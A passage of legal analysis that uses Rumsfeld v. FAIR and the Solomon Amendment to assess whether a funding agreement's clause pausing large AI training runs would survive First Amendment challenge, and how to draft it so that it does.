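An earlier case, *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), is more helpful to a funder. It concerned the Solomon Amendment, under which universities lose specified federal funds if they deny military recruiters the access they give other employers, as FIRE's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc* describes. Law schools challenged the law and lost. The Supreme Court held that it regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that Congress could have required the access directly. The condition reached well beyond the funded activity, since a university could lose money for its physics laboratories because of a decision by its law school.

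The pause clause looks more like the Solomon Amendment, because it forbids a company from running certain computations, much as the CHIPS guardrails forbid building certain factories. But a developer could argue that a language model produces speech and that training one is part of speaking. Courts have not settled this question. If they accept the argument, a ban on large training runs on public machines would probably survive as a rule about how recipients may use the program, but courts would be much more likely to strike down a ban on such runs on private machines.

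A careful drafter would therefore separate the two bans so that a court could strike down one and leave the other in force. The agreement should also avoid requiring the company to declare that pausing is wise or that AI is dangerous, which would come close to the policy statement the Court rejected in 2013. The company can still say publicly that the pause is a mistake, as long as it stops the run.
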